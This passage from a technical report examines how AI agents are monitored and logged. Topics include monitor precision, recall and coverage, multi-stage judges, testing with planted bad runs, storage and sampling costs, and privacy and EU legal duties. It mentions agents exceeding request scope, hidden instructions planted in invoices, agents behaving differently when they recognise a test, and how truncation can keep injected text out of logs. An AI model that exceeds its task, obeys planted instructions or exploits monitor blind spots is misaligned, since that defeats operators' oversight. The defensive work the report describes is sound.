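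If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the monitor raised one moderate alert per 20,000 runs, or 0.005%. Reviewers can manage that many, and the rate is as low as it needs to be given the base rate. But a poor detector that missed most of the bad runs could produce the same alert rate as an excellent one. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the alerts were correct, so the precision is also unknown.

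Two results hint at the monitor's recall. It flagged every run that employees had separately reported, and others that they might have missed. But employees report only the misbehaviour they notice, and conspicuous cases are presumably easier for a monitor to catch too. The latest version also had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several respects. Tarre reports that the company could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic.

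#### Coverage

According to OpenAI, the monitor read more than 99.9% of traffic in March. This figure doesn't measure how many of the bad runs the monitor recognised.

Coverage claims also need checking. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside exercise to estimate how much agent activity OpenAI actually monitored. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports the exercise's finding that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. That period is later than the March figure, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. The attack on Hugging Face began in evaluations where these monitors were not running. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

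#### From finished runs to running ones

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a monitor that the company added for agents that work alone for hours or days. Each step of such a run can look acceptable while the steps together lead to something nobody would approve, so the monitor reads the action sequence as it grows. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

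This leaves the decision to the person who knows the task best but also most wants it finished. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the agent had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it gave no numbers. The company had also built the safeguards in response to those same incidents, so the replay is weak evidence of how well they would catch unfamiliar ones.

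#### Several stages

By October, OpenAI had moved to a four-layer system, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026). In the first layer, classifiers that use little compute scan the model's internal activity for worrying patterns and are allowed many false alarms. Next, a judge model reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent then examines what the judge flags, and for sensitive work a last automated stage compares the transcript with network logs before alerting anyone. Internal coding traffic skips the classifiers and goes straight to the judge.

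Several stages can solve much of the base-rate problem on paper. Take the 1,000,000 runs with 100 bad ones again, and suppose that each of three stages catches 95% of the bad runs it receives (illustrative numbers):

| Stage | Share of good runs it passes on | Good runs left | Bad runs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifier | 10% | 99,990 | 95 |
| Judge model | 1% | 1,000 | 90 |
| Investigating agent | 5% | 50 | 86 |

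A person would read 136 alerts, 63% of them true. This result again assumes that the judge model and the investigating agent make independent errors. If the judge mistakes harmless security work for an attack, the agent may well make the same mistake unless it has evidence the judge lacked. Network logs or a record of who authorised the work would therefore help more than a second review of the same transcript.

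OpenAI's experience suggests that false alarms remain a problem. Diario TI reports that the company lets alerts wake someone at any hour only if they come from the training of its most advanced models. False alarms prevent it from doing the same for other alerts.

### Snowflake's flagged sessions

Unlike OpenAI, the data company Snowflake has published what reviewers concluded about each flagged case. It tested a detector on a fixed set of records of its own agents' work. The detector puts the events of a session in order and splits long sessions into overlapping parts. It selects suspicious items in one stage, judges them in another, and combines the findings into a single result for the session. It is meant to detect people who misuse agents for cyber attacks, and Snowflake says it is not a general detector of agents that leave their task.

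| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 |
| Candidate | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |
| Total | 610 |

Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8% if all 28 open cases turn out to be true positives. The authorised work included security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks, which involve many of the same steps as an attack. Neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence in its verdict distinguished authorised work from attacks well. The reviewers needed to know who had asked for the work, whether that person was allowed to ask for it, what the request covered and what the agent's actions changed. If the log records the delegator, the objective and the result of each call, reviewers already have most of this information when they open a case.

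In some of the confirmed sessions, agents went beyond the apparent scope of a request, although the detector was meant to detect misuse by people. In others, a control had already blocked the attempt.

Snowflake's review rules are worth copying. A reviewer can confirm the finding, mark the session as authorised, or ask for more context. Each decision requires a reason, and nobody can overwrite an earlier one. If the judge model fails or returns something unreadable, the system records a failure and doesn't count the session as harmless.

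The company warns that the figures do not represent accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions. It also mentions 98.2% accuracy for fast decision models, without describing the test. Accuracy is a poor measure of such a system in any case, because if one run in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that never raises an alert is 99.99% accurate.

### Testing a monitor

Recall is the share of bad runs that were caught. The published figures from OpenAI and Snowflake give, at best, the number caught. Snowflake confirmed 21 bad sessions, but the total could be 25 or 2,000, and only a check of the unflagged sessions could narrow that range.

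OpenAI evaluates its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). An operator with one invoice agent can do a smaller version of this. The operator should first finalise the thresholds, the judge model and its instructions, then test them on runs that were not used to set the thresholds.

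#### Planted bad runs

Someone who didn't build the monitor should prepare bad runs to test it, using a copy of the working environment. For the invoice agent, these runs could include invoices from the wrong supplier, hidden instructions, endless loops and false reports. Most should be subtle, since a monitor that catches only obvious failures, such as an invoice agent booking flights, isn't much use.

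If the monitor catches 45 of 50 planted runs, the measured recall is 90%, but the true recall for runs of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. If it catches 180 of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%. Planting a few cases among the alerts sent for review also tests the reviewers, who may be less reliable than the monitor.

The result applies only to the kinds of failure that somebody thought of. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this concern as "eval-awareness". Using real old invoices with small changes makes the agent less likely to recognise the test. Alternatively, the operator can alter the recorded run, so that the agent's behaviour during the test doesn't matter, but the alterations may look artificial to the monitor.

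#### A random sample of unflagged runs

Planted runs can't reveal failures that nobody expected, so somebody should also read a random sample of the runs that raised no alert. The sample can expose common failures quickly, but it is weak evidence about rare ones. In the example with 1,000,000 runs, the detector missed ten bad runs among about 990,000 unflagged ones. A reader who checked 1,000 of these would almost certainly find nothing. By the 3/*n* rule, that result would still be consistent with nearly 3,000 missed bad runs, which would make the detector's recall 3% instead of 90%. Ruling out more than ten missed runs would take a sample of about 300,000.

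It is more efficient to read a larger share of the runs where a miss would matter most. Suppose that in one year the invoice agent has 200 unflagged runs with a message and 10,000 without (illustrative numbers). A reviewer reads all 200 and finds one bad run, then reads a random 300 of the others and also finds one. The estimated number of missed bad runs is

1 + 10,000 × (1 / 300) ≈ 34

If the monitor caught nine bad runs that year, its estimated recall is 9 / (9 + 34), or 21%. This estimate is extremely rough because it rests on two finds, but it would be reason enough to look for what those two runs had in common. Runs that scored just below the threshold also deserve extra reading, with the same weighting.

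OpenAI similarly sends its judge model a random 5% of the activity that its classifiers don't flag, partly because it is still finding out whether the classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A judge model can read far more runs than a person can, but it can't reveal the bad runs that it misses, so people should still read some runs.

#### Results by task type

Suppose the operator plants 80 bad runs in the weekly invoice checks and 20 in the monthly summaries, and the monitor catches 78 and 12 (illustrative numbers). Overall recall is 90%, but it is 98% for the checks and 60% for the summaries. If the summaries go to the company's bank, the 60% figure may matter more. The operator should also break down false alarms by task type, because one type can easily produce most of them and may need its own baseline.

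#### Repeating the test

The operator should repeat the test after every change to the monitor or to the agent's model, prompt or tools. OpenAI found that monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those using two other versions of GPT-5.6. According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledged that part of the advantage came from instructions it had tuned for Sol. An operator who switches to a cheaper judge model and keeps the old instructions could therefore lose recall, and the only visible sign would be fewer alerts, which would look like an improvement.

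Using the same planted runs each time makes the results comparable. If the old monitor caught 45 of 50 and the new one catches 43, the operator should check which runs changed, since a net loss of two could consist of six new misses and four new catches. The operator should also add a few new cases at each repeat and report their results separately, because developers gradually tune a monitor to any test they run often. The good runs should be replayed too, because a new model may take a different but harmless route through the same twelve invoices. Without the replay, the first sign of this would be a week of false alarms.

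## Processing, delay and storage costs

Capturing, storing and scoring events each add separate overhead. Capturing events usually slows an agent by a few per cent at most. The storage needed depends mainly on how often the log saves the same text again. Scoring with judge models can take longer than the run itself.

### Capturing events

Tracing inside the framework adds little overhead because agents spend most of their time waiting for a model. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced eight agent applications with OpenTelemetry on a server with two 32-core AMD processors and two H100 graphics processors. Tracing added 0.1% to the time each request took, and the program that collected the traces used less than 5% of one processor core on average.

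*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) measures a similar overhead without a model. On an Apple M3 Pro, adding instrumentation to a minimal LangGraph program more than quadrupled its running time, from 0.2 to 0.9 milliseconds. *Held While Waiting* (2026) reports median times of 4.23 seconds across 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.97 seconds across 30 calls to public web services that stood in for tools. An extra 0.7 milliseconds would lengthen the median model call by less than 0.02%.

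*AgentTrace* (2026), a logging framework, keeps the delay low by sending events in batches in the background, and a logging failure never stops the agent. This is fine when the agent is reading invoices, but if it sent bank details and its machine then crashed, the event could be lost with the unsent batch. For irreversible actions, the gateway should store the event before passing on the call.

Capturing activity in the operating system adds more overhead. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three programming tasks with and without AgentSight, three times each, on an Ubuntu server. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using a newer version of Claude Code, with five runs per task on a four-core Intel Xeon machine with 8 GB of memory. They also tested their own tool, AgentLoupe.

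| Task | AgentSight (Zheng and colleagues) | AgentSight (Bao and colleagues) | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Zheng and colleagues advertise an overhead of "less than 3%". That is the average of their three tasks, two of which exceeded it. None of these figures is precise, because an agent makes a different number of model calls on each run. AgentLoupe with one function switched off even appeared to make compiling 0.1% faster.

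That function, which labels the files and network connections the agent touches, accounts for most of AgentLoupe's extra overhead. Suppose an agent writes a script and schedules it to run an hour later. AgentSight would miss what the script does, because the system's scheduler starts it outside the agent's processes. AgentLoupe finds the label on the file and can link the script's actions to the original model call. Bao and colleagues demonstrated this with one such attack, but they have not measured how often the labels link unrelated events. The extra overhead is harder to justify for an agent that can't write or schedule programs, such as the invoice agent.

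### Storing events

Suppose a run has 40 steps, and each step adds 1,500 tokens, or about 6 kB of text, to the conversation (illustrative numbers). The agent sends the model the whole conversation at every step. If the log stores all of it each time, it stores 6 kB at the first step, 12 kB at the next and 240 kB at the last:

6 kB × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 6 kB × 820 ≈ 4.9 MB

If a run has 40 steps and each adds 6 kB of text, storing only the new text at each step takes 240 kB, while storing all the accumulated text at each step takes 4.9 MB. At 10,000 runs a day, the totals are 2.4 GB and 49 GB. The gap widens in longer runs, with an 80-step run taking 480 kB or 19.4 MB.

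Wang and colleagues recorded the input and output tokens of every model call in real applications. Their traces averaged 4.6 MB per request, and the largest was 27 MB.

OpenTelemetry's current format makes it likely that conversation history will be stored repeatedly. According to Greptime, the earlier conventions logged each message as a separate event, so long conversations produced many small events. Since version 1.37, a single field has held all the messages sent to the model, so an operator who turns on content capture may store the history again at every call.

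An operator with few runs can ignore the problem. If the invoice agent makes 200 runs a week, each with 26 steps of the same size, storing the whole conversation every time takes about 22 GB a year. By comparison, *Mint* (2024) reports that five ordinary software services at Alibaba stored an average of 7,639 GB of traces a day.

#### Storing each text once

*Deduplication* means storing identical text only once. The log can give each message an identifier and list, for every model call, the identifiers of the messages in the model's input. The list is necessary because some agents shorten or drop old messages to save space. Without it, an analyst couldn't tell whether the model still had the accountant's request in its input when it chose supplier B's invoices.

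Fingerprints let the log store a system prompt, tool description or invoice once, even if it appears in many runs. Later events contain only its fingerprint. The tracing layer in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can record a fingerprint and a short preview of each prompt, so a person can recognise the prompt without opening the full text. In the tests in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, fingerprinting a text of roughly 260 kB added only about 0.75 milliseconds.

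But even a small change produces a new fingerprint. Wang and colleagues found that one application put the time at the start of its system prompt, which prevented almost all reuse of cached model input. The changing time would also defeat deduplication of the prompt, because every copy would be different, so such values belong in a separate field.

#### Keeping metadata longer than content

Suppose each event has 1 kB of metadata, such as names, times, versions and short argument values. At 10,000 runs of 40 steps a day, the metadata adds 0.4 GB to the 2.4 GB of new content each day. Keeping everything for a year would take about 1,020 GB, compared with about 220 GB if content were kept for only 30 days and metadata for a year.

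Keeping metadata longer than full content suits behavioural monitoring because a baseline needs a long history of tool names, counts and destinations, but seldom the full text of old invoices. The content of a flagged run should be kept until somebody closes the case. Legal duties may affect both retention periods.

Greptime describes an OpenTelemetry option that makes it easier to keep content and traces for different periods. The operator puts the content in external storage, with its own access rights and deletion rules, and leaves only a reference in the trace. If several runs share a deduplicated text, the operator can delete it only when it is no longer needed for any of them. The operator should keep the text's fingerprint after deletion, so that an analyst can check whether a supplier's copy of an invoice matches the one the agent read.

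#### Sampling

*Sampling* means keeping only some of the traces. According to *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025), a common method is to keep a fixed random share, such as 5%, and to decide at the start of each request whether to keep its trace. If 10 of each day's 10,000 runs are bad, a 5% sample will miss all ten on about 60% of days. The sample will also be repetitive. *Gleaner* (2026) describes a test system of ordinary web services in which the most common 24.3% of execution paths accounted for 82.3% of the traces.

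Sampling individual events is worse because it breaks up action sequences. If the log keeps each event with a probability of one half, it keeps both events of a consecutive pair only a quarter of the time. The sequence "invoice, order, invoice, order" might become "invoice, invoice", as if the agent had skipped an order. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite as a precedent network monitoring, where operators may log one packet in 1,000. That rate works for estimating traffic, but it would leave no events from most 26-call runs. Their main advice, to monitor high-risk agents more heavily than low-risk ones, doesn't depend on such sampling.

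*Tail sampling* postpones the choice of which traces to keep until OpenTelemetry's collector has all the spans of a trace. The operator can then keep every run with a refused call, a message, a new destination or a high score, plus 5% of the rest. According to the training company KodeKloud, the collector holds each trace until it is complete or a set waiting time runs out. The waiting time has to be longer than the longest run, or the collector may discard a six-hour run on the basis of its first few minutes.

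The operator must also correct for the sampling before using the data in a baseline. Suppose 4 of 200 runs include a message, and tail sampling keeps all four but only 1 in 20 of the other 196, or about 10 runs. Messages then seem to occur in 4 of 14 runs, or 29%. Counting each of the 10 runs without a message as 20 gives 4 in 204, close to the true 2%.

Tail sampling still discards bad runs that match none of the rules. The run with the false report looks ordinary, and nobody may notice the fraud for three weeks. A safer policy is to keep the metadata of every run, keep all content for 30 days, and then apply tail sampling only to the content. *Trace Sampling 2.0* proposes a related approach for ordinary software, keeping selected spans instead of whole traces.

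### How long scoring takes

Advani timed Trajectory Guard and several judge models. The judges he called over the internet were DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, which are now old. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) gives more recent timings, from tests of judges for chatbots in Singapore's public service. Each judge read a conversation and decided whether it contained an attack.

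The table shows the delay if an agent waits for a check at each of 40 steps. A run with 40 model calls and 40 tool calls would take 208 seconds without checks, based on the median times in *Held While Waiting*.

| Checker | One check | 40 checks | Added to a 208-second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard on a T4 graphics processor | 32 ms | 1.3 s | 0.6% |
| Trajectory Guard on an ordinary Xeon processor | 161 ms | 6.4 s | 3% |
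| Advani's judges, over the internet | 557–735 ms | 22–29 s | 11–14% |
| Four Gemini Flash judges (Le and colleagues) | 1.44–2.02 s | 58–81 s | 28–39% |

The newer judges were slower, probably because Le and colleagues had them write out their reasoning and criticise a draft verdict before giving the final one. *MCAIR* (2026) reports similar times, about 1 to 3 seconds per judge call. The relative delay could be larger in practice, because *Held While Waiting* found that deployed agents spent less time waiting than its test calls did.

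Judging an agent's work can take longer than the work itself. In *Taming Scylla* (2026), coding agents finished a trivial task in 25 to 41 seconds, and three judges then needed 128 to 178 seconds to evaluate the result. On longer tasks, the agent's time would be a larger share of the total.

A judge may also slow down as the run grows. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) reports that, without caching, the response time of a language model directing a robot rose from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85 seconds late in it. In a later test with caching, the median was 4.9 seconds. Caching lets the provider reuse its work on the unchanged beginning of a prompt, so a judge's prompt should start with the instructions and earlier steps and end with the newest step.

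### How much a judge reads

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of a judge, which in simplified form is

cost = *p*(in) × tokens read + *p*(out) × *s* × tokens written

Here *p*(in) and *p*(out) are the prices per token, and *s* is the number of answers the judge gives at each check. Some of the monitors in that benchmark average five answers. The number of tokens the judge reads depends on how often it checks and how much of the run it reads each time. The table uses the same 40 steps of 1,500 tokens.

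| What the judge reads | Tokens per run |
|---|---|
| The whole run so far, after every step | 1,230,000 |
| The last five steps, after every step | 285,000 |
| The whole run so far, after every tenth step | 150,000 |
| Only the newest step, after every step | 60,000 |
| The whole run, once at the end | 60,000 |

The judge's own instructions add more tokens at every check. For 10,000 runs a day, rereading the whole run so far after every step requires 12.3 billion tokens, while reading it once at the end requires 600 million. Reading only the newest step at each check takes as few tokens as reading once at the end, but the judge then can't recognise harmless-looking steps that combine into a harmful sequence. Reading more also exposes the judge to more misleading text, which *ScopeJudge* (2026) notes can come from the agent's reasoning as well as from tool results.

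The choice of model can affect cost as much as the amount of text does. In *AutoRAS* (2026), judging 100 recorded runs cost $4.89 with GPT-5.4, which was 96.4% accurate, and $0.17 with DeepSeek-V3.2, which was 96.2% accurate. Judging 10,000 similar runs a day would cost $489 or $17. Those runs answered knowledge and mathematics questions, so the cheaper model might not do as well at detecting an attack.

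### When to check

A check before an action can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for it. A judge that runs in parallel with the agent adds no delay, but the agent may act before the verdict arrives. If each step takes 5.2 seconds, as in the 208-second run, a judge that needs 2 seconds will usually finish before the next tool call, while one that needs 30 seconds will be about six steps behind. A check after the run is the cheapest way to have a judge read everything, but it comes too late to stop any of the agent's actions.

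The invoice agent can wait for some checks and not others. Reading an invoice changes nothing, so the agent can continue while the judge checks that step. Before "send message", the gateway should wait until the judge has finished all outstanding checks and approved the message. In a run with one message, the accountant might wait an extra 2 seconds, compared with 52 seconds if the agent waited at all 26 calls. After the run, a judge can read the whole sequence once and compare the report with the orders.

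### Using cheap checks to select what a judge reads

A tiered monitor applies lightweight checks to everything and sends only selected steps or runs to a judge. Fixed rules are fast enough to check every call. Those in *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) took about 110 to 260 microseconds on average in a test with a simulated model. Count limits and Markov scores also need very little computing.

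Operators who run their own models can add *probes*, which are classifiers of the model's internal activity, like those in OpenAI's first layer. A probe in *MCAIR* took 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds to run after the system had captured this activity. Customers who use a model over the internet usually cannot access its internal activity.

Tiered monitoring can greatly reduce computation. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers for policy violations from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving the heavier analysis for what that check flagged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which a probe backed by a language model achieved most of the language model's performance with little more computation than the probe alone. Both examples concern misuse of models rather than agents that leave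 their task.

*StepShield* estimates that fixed patterns can classify 74.2% of an agent's steps, leaving the rest to a judge at $0.0003 per step. For 10,000 runs a day of 40 steps each, this would cut the daily cost from $120 to about $31. But in the same paper, fixed patterns alone flagged most of the good runs, so they may well misclassify many steps.

The results of *Agent-Sentry* show a similar risk. One version used the judge for only 3.1% of decisions on the researchers' own benchmark and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs there, but it allowed only 69.1% on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Another version allowed about 95% on those two benchmarks and took 5.46 seconds per run instead of 4.30, which seems a small delay for so many fewer interruptions.

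Suppose low-compute checks flag 5% of 10,000 daily runs, and a judge reads each flagged run once, plus a random 5% of the others. The judge reads 975 runs a day, or 58.5 million tokens. Reading every run once would take about ten times as many tokens, and rereading every run after each step would take more than 200 times as many.

Most runs that the low-compute checks miss will reach the judge only if they are in the random sample. If those checks compared runs only with the baseline, the wrong-supplier run would have about a one-in-twenty chance of reaching the judge. The checks should therefore also apply the fixed limits from the stated objective.

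## Privacy costs and legal duties

Agent logs also reduce privacy for the people whose data ends up in them, including the users who give the agent its tasks and everyone who appears in the files and messages it reads. Three accountants might use the invoice agent, but its logs could name several hundred people who work for suppliers (illustrative numbers).

### What one event reveals

The table goes through the event from the extra-request run, in which the agent sent supplier A a message.

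| Field | Content of the event | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and versions | `invoice-checker` 3.2, model, prompt fingerprint | Nothing about a person |
| Delegator | `accountant-07` | An employee, because the company can look up the code |
| Objective | The accountant's own sentences | Anything she typed, such as a colleague's illness as the reason for the hurry |
| Times | Request changed at 12:06, message sent at 12:09 | When she was working, and that she changed her request |
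| Arguments | "Supplier A, accounts", 412 characters | A named person, if the supplier is self-employed |
| Source | `report-2207` | Where to find the full report |
| Destination | `addr-118` | An email address, to anyone who also has the address book |
| Memory | Empty | In other runs, notes the agent kept about people |
| Decision | Allowed | In other runs, a refused action under the accountant's code |
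| Reasoning | Empty | In other runs, quotations from any of the other fields |

A log of "read invoice" events reveals more if it includes what the agent read. An invoice may contain a contact's name, phone number and bank account, and one from a clinic could name the employee who had the treatment. None of these people gave the agent a task, and most don't know the agent exists.

Passwords and API keys, the codes that give programs access to a service, can also end up in a log. An agent may pass one as an argument, a command may print one, or a user may paste one into a request. The risk is greater for coding agents, which routinely open configuration files, than for the invoice agent.

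A single timestamp reveals little, but at 200 runs a week, six months of logs contain about 5,200 requests. A manager could use them to work out when each accountant usually starts, how long she is away at lunch, and how often she corrects her own requests. The manager would need only the delegator's code and the timestamps, so turning off content capture doesn't prevent this.

### Why the log is a target

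An agent system brings together users' prompts, company data and keys to other services. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that this makes it "an attractive target". A full-content log copies much of this material and keeps it after the run. A password may stay in the log for months after someone deletes the file it came from. An intruder could find extracts from the order system, the mail server and the invoice archive in the log, without having to break into all three.

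The agencies also advise operators to keep comprehensive logs and to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory and internal reasoning. This makes the log more useful to attackers as well as analysts. Their recommendation to give agents credentials that expire when the job is complete limits the damage, because an attacker can't use an expired credential found in an old log.

An agent should not be able to read the log either. Otherwise, one supplier's invoice could contain hidden instructions for the invoice agent to search the log for other suppliers' bank details.

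### Leaving content out

OpenTelemetry's libraries leave out content unless somebody opts in, whereas Agent Beacon records full telemetry by default, according to Help Net Security. A company that uses Beacon can leave out prompt text, raw attributes, command output or raw diffs, which show the exact changes to a file.

Leaving out command output often loses little useful information, because the command itself may be enough to raise an alert. Leaving out prompts loses much more, because an analyst who saw that a coding agent had read a file of secrets could no longer check whether the developer had asked it to. A structured list of limits can replace part of the prompt. For example, "Suppliers: A" reveals less about the accountant than her whole message does, and it is enough to detect the wrong-supplier run.

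OpenTelemetry recommends storing content externally for production systems with sensitive data. It also says the function that uploads the content should run whether or not the system keeps the trace, so a company that keeps 5% of its traces could still be storing the content of every run.

### Redacting content before storage

One of Beacon's modes redacts the chosen content fields on the user's machine, removing or masking sensitive passages, and limits the fields' size before writing them to the log. Another mode keeps the chosen fields, also limited in size, in local or customer-controlled logs. The second mode can keep the data away from outside companies, but it doesn't help a developer who is worried about her employer seeing it.

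It is best to redact an event before it leaves the machine. If a central program redacts it later, the original text has already crossed the network and may remain in a queue or a backup. An operator can use OpenTelemetry's upload function to redact messages before the library records them.

Redaction software is good at recognising values with a regular form, such as card numbers and many API keys, but worse at recognising a password given in a sentence. It can also mask too much. If it mistakes a ten-digit order number for a phone number, the monitor can no longer match the invoice to the order. A size limit on logged content lets an attacker keep the hidden instruction out of the log by putting it at the end of a long invoice.

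Replacing a sensitive value with a label for its type preserves more evidence than deleting it. In the hidden-instruction run, a record that the agent sent "[bank account]" to an unknown address would justify an alert. If the log contained only "[removed]", a reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent had sent bank details or something harmless.

### Replacing names with aliases

Removing names from the log can hide a bad run completely. For the wrong-supplier run, the log would contain "read invoice from [supplier]" twelve times, the same as for an ordinary run.

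Suppose the software instead replaces supplier A with "supplier K" and supplier B with "supplier Q" wherever they appear. The log contains nine reads for supplier K and three for supplier Q. If the objective's limit also uses the name "supplier K", the monitor can flag the three reads for supplier Q without receiving either supplier's real name.

Aliases work only if the objective, arguments and results use the same one for each supplier. If the software treats "supplier A" in the accountant's request and "Supplier A Ltd" on the invoice as two companies, every ordinary run will seem to deviate from its objective. Basing aliases on supplier numbers from the accounts system avoids most such errors.

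The operator also has to decide how long an alias lasts.

| How the log records suppliers | Supplier B's invoice in a supplier A task | First message to a new address | What could identify a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real names | Visible | Visible | The name |
| Names removed | Hidden | Hidden | Other details, such as goods and amounts |
| New aliases for each run | Visible | Hidden, unless software checks the address first | The list of aliases, or details within the run |
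| Permanent aliases | Visible | Visible | The list of aliases, or a pattern over months |

Permanent aliases allow the monitor to compare destinations across runs, but they also help a reader work out who each alias stands for. For example, a supplier that sends the same large invoice on the first of every month is probably the landlord. If aliases change with each run, the gateway can compare the real address with the baseline first and mark the event "known" or "new", so the monitor gets the result without the address.

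Before a model reads a session, Snowflake's software replaces identities with aliases that last for that session only, redacts sensitive text, and scans the result for anything it missed. If the scan finds something, the whole session fails, so the model never receives a partly cleaned version. Authorised reviewers can still access the real identities, which are kept outside the text the model reads.

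Snowflake has not published how many sessions fail this scan. Sessions that handle passwords probably fail more often than others, and they are among the most important to check, so someone has to deal with each failure.

Aliases can also remove context that a judge model needs, such as whether the requester had the authority to ask for the work. Including the person's department in the alias, as in "person 3, accounts department" rather than just "person 3", may preserve that context.

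### Fingerprints and categories

A fingerprint can replace a text if the monitor only needs to check whether two texts are identical, but it protects short values poorly. Anyone with a list of 2,000 supplier addresses can compute all their fingerprints in less than a second and look for matches in the log. A *keyed fingerprint* includes a secret key in the calculation, which prevents this as long as the key is stored away from the log.

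Fingerprints also hide similarity. If an attacker's address differs from supplier A's by one letter, the two fingerprints will look unrelated, so an analyst won't notice the imitation.

Categories such as "known supplier" or "€1,000 to €5,000" often contain enough information for a baseline, but somebody has to choose them before knowing what will go wrong. If accountants must approve invoices above €4,000, a series of invoices for €3,990 would be suspicious, but the log would show only that each was between €1,000 and €5,000.

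### Reviewer access and retention

An operator can keep full content and restrict who sees it. Most analysts would work with scores, tool names and aliases. To open the content of a run, a reviewer would need a case number and a reason, and the system would log the access. These restrictions don't reduce what the automated monitor can detect, but they slow down investigations. An agent could keep leaking data over a weekend while an analyst waits for permission, so the system needs a way to grant emergency access and review it afterwards.

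Short retention limits how much a thief can steal at once, but also how far back an analyst can look. Suppose the company deletes log content after seven days, and the accounts department discovers the false report after three weeks. The company can still compare the original invoice with the order, since both are in the accounts system, but it can no longer see the text that the model received just before it wrote the report.

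### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its logging duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, such systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes of these records:

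- to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have changed substantially;
- to help the provider, the company that develops the system, to monitor it after release;
- to help the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

These purposes don't obviously require the full text of every message. A log of actions, short arguments and outcomes could arguably satisfy them.

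The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period. Article 19 places a matching duty on providers, which is also listed in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

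These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An agent may get a new model or new tools several times a year, and any of these changes could arguably end the exemption. The version fields in the log would help a company show what changed and when.

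#### When an ordinary agent falls outside

Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Matching a company's invoices to its orders isn't on that list, so the invoice agent would normally fall outside the high-risk duties. The classification depends mainly on what a system is for, so being an agent doesn't by itself make a system high-risk.

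The agent could become high-risk if the company used it to judge whether a self-employed supplier was creditworthy, because that could count as credit assessment. The monitoring can also become high-risk, because Annex III's employment entry covers AI systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A monitor that looks for stolen bank details has a different purpose. But if the company used AI to rank accountants by how quickly they work with the agent, it could well have to meet the high-risk duties for the ranking system, though not for the agent.

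Companies whose AI systems are not high-risk still have some duties under the Act. For example, the amended Article 4 requires all providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy.

The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, order some companies to keep the data needed to check their compliance with the Act. This power generally covers companies that develop both a model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with Codex. These companies need a way to suspend automatic deletion.

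### The GDPR and employees

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in agent logs whether or not the agent is high-risk. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, with narrow exceptions. One exception lets companies process sensitive data, such as health data, to detect and correct bias in AI systems. It doesn't cover security monitoring, so the invoice agent's operator can't rely on it to keep the clinic's invoice in a log.

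Under the GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation*, a company must specify why it collects personal data and may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. If it tells its accountants that it keeps the log to detect compromised agents, it can't simply use the same log to assess how fast the accountants work.

*Data minimisation* limits personal data to what the purpose requires, so the company needs a reason for each field it logs. It has a good reason to record which supplier an invoice came from, because the wrong-supplier run would otherwise go unnoticed. Logging the full text of every invoice in every ordinary run is harder to justify. A related rule limits how long the company may keep data that identifies people. Aliases help the company comply with both rules, but if it can reverse them, the log still counts as personal data.

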